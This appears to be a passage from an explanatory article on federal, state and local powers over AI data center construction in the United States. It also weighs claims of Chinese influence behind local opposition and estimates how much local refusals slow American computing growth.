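In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, on the same day the White House released its Action Plan. The order covers projects that need at least 100 megawatts or $500 million in investment, among others. Agencies were to exempt more of these projects from full environmental review, add them to a permitting program with public deadlines, and look for a simpler permit for construction in wetlands and streams.

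The order does very little about local refusals. Faster permits help a developer only if the project needs a federal permit, and federal environmental review applies when a project uses federal money or land or requires a federal permit. A company that builds on dry private farmland with its own money may need neither the permit nor the review, but it will still need the county's approval.

Building on federal land avoids local refusals more directly, because a county usually can't use zoning to stop the federal government from using its own property. The law is less certain for private companies on that land. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court let a state require an environmental permit from a private company mining in a national forest. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the state could not have dictated how the land was used. A data center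 company that leases federal land can therefore probably avoid a county's zoning but not all state environmental law.

In July 2025, the Energy Department chose four of its sites to host data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The sites already have security, and some have high-capacity power lines left over from the nuclear weapons program. But neighbors still share a grid and a water supply with the companies' data centers.

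Congress could do more to override local refusals of data centers. It has limited cities' control over cell towers, which gave the FCC a basis for its 2018 order on 5G antennas, and it lets a federal agency approve interstate gas pipelines over local objections. It has passed no similar law for data centers. Even the White House's March 2026 framework for overriding state AI laws would leave zoning of AI infrastructure to the states.

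Some members of Congress want the federal government to stop construction instead. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause new AI data centers nationwide until Congress passes laws to protect the public. The race argument is strongest against this proposal, because developers could not avoid the pause by moving to another state. The bill has not become law.

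| Level of government | Main powers over data centers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and counties | Zoning and building permits | Hundreds of moratoriums and other restrictions in force |
| States | Can limit local powers, issue many environmental permits, regulate electricity rates and grant tax breaks | West Virginia overrides local rules; Texas ordered a halt to permits in September |
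| Federal government | Some environmental permits, federal land, parts of the grid | 2025 order speeds federal permits and offers land; no national moratorium or zoning override |

### The claim that China is behind the opposition

Industry groups and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, have argued that China is driving the opposition to American data centers. OpenAI has reported finding Chinese accounts that made cartoons about data centers. Researchers quoted by WIRED have disputed the claim.

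An attempt by China would not be surprising. If computing power matters as much as the race argument holds, slowing data center construction in the United States would help China, and a few cartoons cost almost nothing to make. OpenAI can see how people use its products, which outsiders can't, so its report is useful evidence that someone tried. The company needs more data centers and benefits if people blame foreigners for opposition to them, but that isn't a reason to think it invented the accounts.

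Showing that the attempt worked is much harder. Investigators would have to know how many Americans saw the material, whether those people already opposed data centers, and whether they changed their minds more than similar people who hadn't seen it. Research on an earlier campaign gives reason for caution. Gregory Eady and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* in 2023 that about 1% of Twitter users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts during the 2016 election. They found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

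The change in opinion on data centers was also very large, with opposition to a nearby data center rising by 33 points in a year in Heatmap Pro's polls. The United States has roughly 175 million registered voters, so that amounts to nearly 60 million people. A foreign campaign that changed so many people's opinions would have been hard to miss.

The timing of local restrictions fits the ordinary explanation that people respond when someone proposes a large building near them. However, 256 counties acted without a recorded project, which suggests that people there were responding to something beyond their own county. Supporters of the China theory could cite these counties, but residents could have learned about the issue from American news reports, national campaign groups and rising electricity bills.

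Online discussions offer some evidence for each side. *The Infrastructure Divide* categorized the arguments against data centers in 798 Reddit posts. About 43% of the arguments concerned water, electricity and other resources, and 34% concerned secrecy and how companies and officials choose sites. These are mostly the complaints people make at hearings. However, posts with emotional or provocative political language got the most attention, and those are the easiest kind for an influence campaign to produce. The study didn't test whether any accounts were foreign.

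Officials would still have to answer the opponents' complaints even if China had spread some of them. If a data center would raise a town's electricity bills, that would be true no matter who publicized it. Governments have good reason to expose and remove covert foreign accounts, but finding those accounts doesn't show that residents are wrong about a project.

### How much refusals slow the country

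*The Infrastructure Divide* cites a widely used estimate that local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion in data center projects between May 2024 and March 2025. The figure comes from Data Center Watch, which counted about $18 billion as blocked and $46 billion as delayed. The total doesn't show how much computing power the country lost, because a delayed project may still open and a developer that gives up on one site may build the same data center in another county.

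Miklian's main comparison covered 898 projects, 110 of them in counties with early restrictions. If those restrictions did cut construction starts by eight percentage points, a rough estimate is that they stopped or delayed nine projects, or 1% of the total. At the pessimistic end of the interval, the estimate is 18, or 2%. Developers had canceled 95 projects, about 11%, for all reasons, including money and electricity.

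To see what this means for the race, suppose that American computing power would normally grow fourfold in a year, all of it from new data centers, and that a share *f* of the new capacity arrives a year late. At the end of the year the country has 4 − 3*f* times its original computing power instead of 4 times. The setback in months is

12 × ln(4 / (4 − 3*f*)) / ln 4

| Share of new capacity delayed by a year | Setback at the end of that year |
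|---|---|
| 2% | 4 days |
| 10% | 3 weeks |
| 45% | 3.6 months |

The first row is close to the pessimistic estimate for early local restrictions, if the affected projects were of average size. The last row uses a Goldman Sachs figure, which Stanciuc quotes, that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned American capacity. A one-year halt in all of those states would set the country back by nearly its whole lead over China, going by the lowest estimates of that lead.

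That is an extreme case. The states might only tighten their rules or end tax breaks, and many projects are already under construction. AI progress also depends on more than computing power, and the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. Supporters of the race argument have a fair point that refusals could add up, particularly at the state level, but their case is much weaker against a single town that wants six months to write a noise rule.

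A short local pause may not delay a project if the developer is already waiting for electricity. In 2024 Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia, warned that the largest new data centers could wait up to seven years for a connection. A company that keeps its place in that queue during a 180-day moratorium loses no time, provided the town eventually approves the project. If the town refuses, the company may have to start again at the back of another utility's queue, which could delay it by years.

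Building elsewhere also works less well as more places refuse. Companies can train models far from users, so they can look for remote sites with spare power, but good sites are scarce. *The Infrastructure Divide* cites figures showing that less than 3% of North American data center space was vacant in 2025, and that customers had leased more than 90% of new capacity before it opened. A company that loses a site therefore can't simply rent the same computing power while it looks for another.
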